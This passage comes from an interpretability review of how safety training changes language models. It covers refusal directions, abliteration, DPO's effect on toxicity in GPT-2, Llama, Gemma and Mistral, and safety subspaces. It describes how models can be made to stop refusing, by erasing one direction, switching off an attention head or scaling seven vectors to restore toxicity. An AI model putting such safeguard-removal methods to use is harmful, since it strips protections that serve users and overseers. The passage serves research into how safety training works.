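This is good evidence that safety training can work through a small, selective change, but the artificial setting may exaggerate how concentrated that change is. The models learned to replace every refusal with one special token, and Labunets's results suggest that such uniformity concentrates refusal in fewer directions. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared base models with finished chat models, so the differences include everything learned in post-training.

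Preference training can also suppress a behaviour without removing the ability behind it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, an older model that continues text and has not learned to refuse requests. They found vectors in its MLP blocks that promote insults and obscenities when the corresponding neurons are active. Training the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic continuations then lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

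Training left the toxic vectors and every other part of the model almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new weights. But many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. The researchers could bring the toxicity back, raising the score to 0.458, by multiplying just seven vectors by ten. These vectors control when particular toxic neurons activate.

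*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the earlier study, revised this explanation after comparing GPT-2 medium with three larger models. Changing only the 256 most toxic neurons in each model to their post-DPO activity reproduced 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, but only about 3% in Llama-3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them lowered toxicity and the others raised it.

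The revision supports the earlier finding that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, but not the claim that it works mainly by making them less active. It also changes the interpretation of the experiment with the seven vectors. Multiplying them by ten probably made a few toxic neurons active enough to overwhelm the effect of training. It probably didn't reverse the changes training had made, since most of those were elsewhere.

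Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found further signs that safety and ordinary learning share the same weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of the new change that lay along these directions. Keeping this part improved mathematics more than keeping the part along random directions, but it also increased harmfulness more. When the training data were 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, removing the part along the safety directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy.

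Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful prompts activate overlapping regions, and conclude that no linear subspace contains safety alone. This is compatible with the discovery of a refusal direction, which comes from the difference between the average activations of two groups. Those averages can differ even if both groups vary along the same directions. The refusal direction can also control whether the model refuses even if it isn't exclusive to safety.

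### From easy removal to compact storage

Those who argue that refusal is stored compactly often point out that erasing one direction can stop a model from refusing. If refusal depended on much of the network, they reason, erasing something so small would leave refusal mostly intact.

Removing one direction can stop a model from refusing even if the computation behind refusal is spread across many weights, so it doesn't show that refusal is stored compactly. Suppose a model calculates a number $s$ from the whole prompt and refuses whenever $s$ is above a positive threshold. Setting $s$ to zero stops every refusal, whether the model needed ten weights or ten billion to calculate it. Similarly, cutting the wire to a fire alarm's siren silences it even if hundreds of smoke detectors can trigger it.

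In the GPT-2 experiment, DPO made the model less toxic through tiny changes throughout its layers, but altering seven vectors was enough to bring the toxicity back. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed 7,168 of the model's roughly 355 million parameters, or 0.002%. DPO had changed far more of them, so the size of the edit is a poor guide to the size of the trained change.

Removing other kinds of small components can also make a model unsafe. Wei and colleagues removed individual weights, and Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues in which switching off one attention head increased the rate of harmful replies 16-fold. These results don't prove that the model stores refusal in several places. The removals may overlap, since an attention head could write along the refusal direction, or they may interrupt the same process at different points.

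A defender of compact storage can reply that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests. Removing the direction could stop refusal just by breaking something refusal needs, but adding more of that thing wouldn't cause refusal. Similarly, cutting a building's power would silence its siren, but supplying more power wouldn't set it off. Since adding the direction causes refusal, and removing it stops refusal while leaving most other abilities intact, the direction acts as a switch for refusal.

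The reply shows that refusal is controlled compactly, at least for ordinary harmful requests in the models where both tests work well. Training could instead have produced many independent routes to refusal, and removing one direction would then have had little effect. Llama 2's refusals under its default system prompt suggest that some models do have another route.

### What a switch leaves elsewhere

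Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests on any subject, so the direction itself can't determine which requests deserve a refusal. Earlier parts of the network have to compute that from the prompt and adjust the activations along the direction accordingly.

Recognising harm may involve a large part of the network. Wei and colleagues point out that a model asked for five steps to commit fraud has to understand that the user wants a list of steps and that fraud is illegal before it can respond appropriately. They trained a linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2 7B, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Probes show only correlation, but the result fits a widespread process better than a single harm detector. Switching off the heads with the most accurate probes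 also removed refusal less effectively than removing the selected weights.

The wording of the refusal also comes from outside the vector. The vector was the same for every request, so it couldn't have supplied the reference to yoga when Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga. Later layers must have combined the signal to refuse with the model's representation of the request, then used the model's general ability to write sentences.

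Abliteration leaves most of this machinery in place, including the matrices that read from the residual stream. If a researcher added the vector back while an abliterated model was running, those matrices should still respond to it, and the model should refuse again. This experiment would show how much of the machinery survived the edit.

How compact refusal looks therefore depends on what one counts as part of it. What safety training added may be quite small, as Jain and colleagues found, especially if the base model could already recognise dangerous requests and imitate an assistant declining them. But understanding a request and explaining why the model won't help may involve most of the network, and most of that would also be needed for helpful answers.

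### Why other dispositions may differ

A model's other dispositions, such as honesty or caution, may be harder to switch off than refusal. Refusal is a trained response to a particular kind of request. The choice is often close to yes or no and is largely made before the model starts writing, and refusals tend to use the same few phrases. These features make it more plausible that a single direction controls refusal. Honesty, by contrast, affects what a model claims throughout a conversation, and a dishonest answer to one question may have little in common with a dishonest answer to another.

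Toxicity is a useful comparison because researchers have studied both how training reduces it and how well a single direction controls it. Yang and colleagues used a linear probe to find a toxicity direction in each of their four models, then subtracted it from the last layer's activations. The table shows the average toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | Direction subtracted | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
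| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

Subtracting one direction achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. A stronger subtraction might have reduced toxicity further, but the researchers limited its strength to preserve the quality of the text. Toxicity therefore seems partly controllable through one direction, even though DPO reduced it by shifting the activity of neurons throughout the model.

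The side effects of abliteration can't show how models store other dispositions. If an abliterated model remains honest, its honesty doesn't depend much on the refusal direction, but it could still depend on another single direction. To find out, researchers would have to look for that direction and test whether removing it makes the model dishonest and adding it makes the model more honest. Even if both tests succeeded, they would show only that a single direction can control honesty. The model might still need much of its network to work out what is true.
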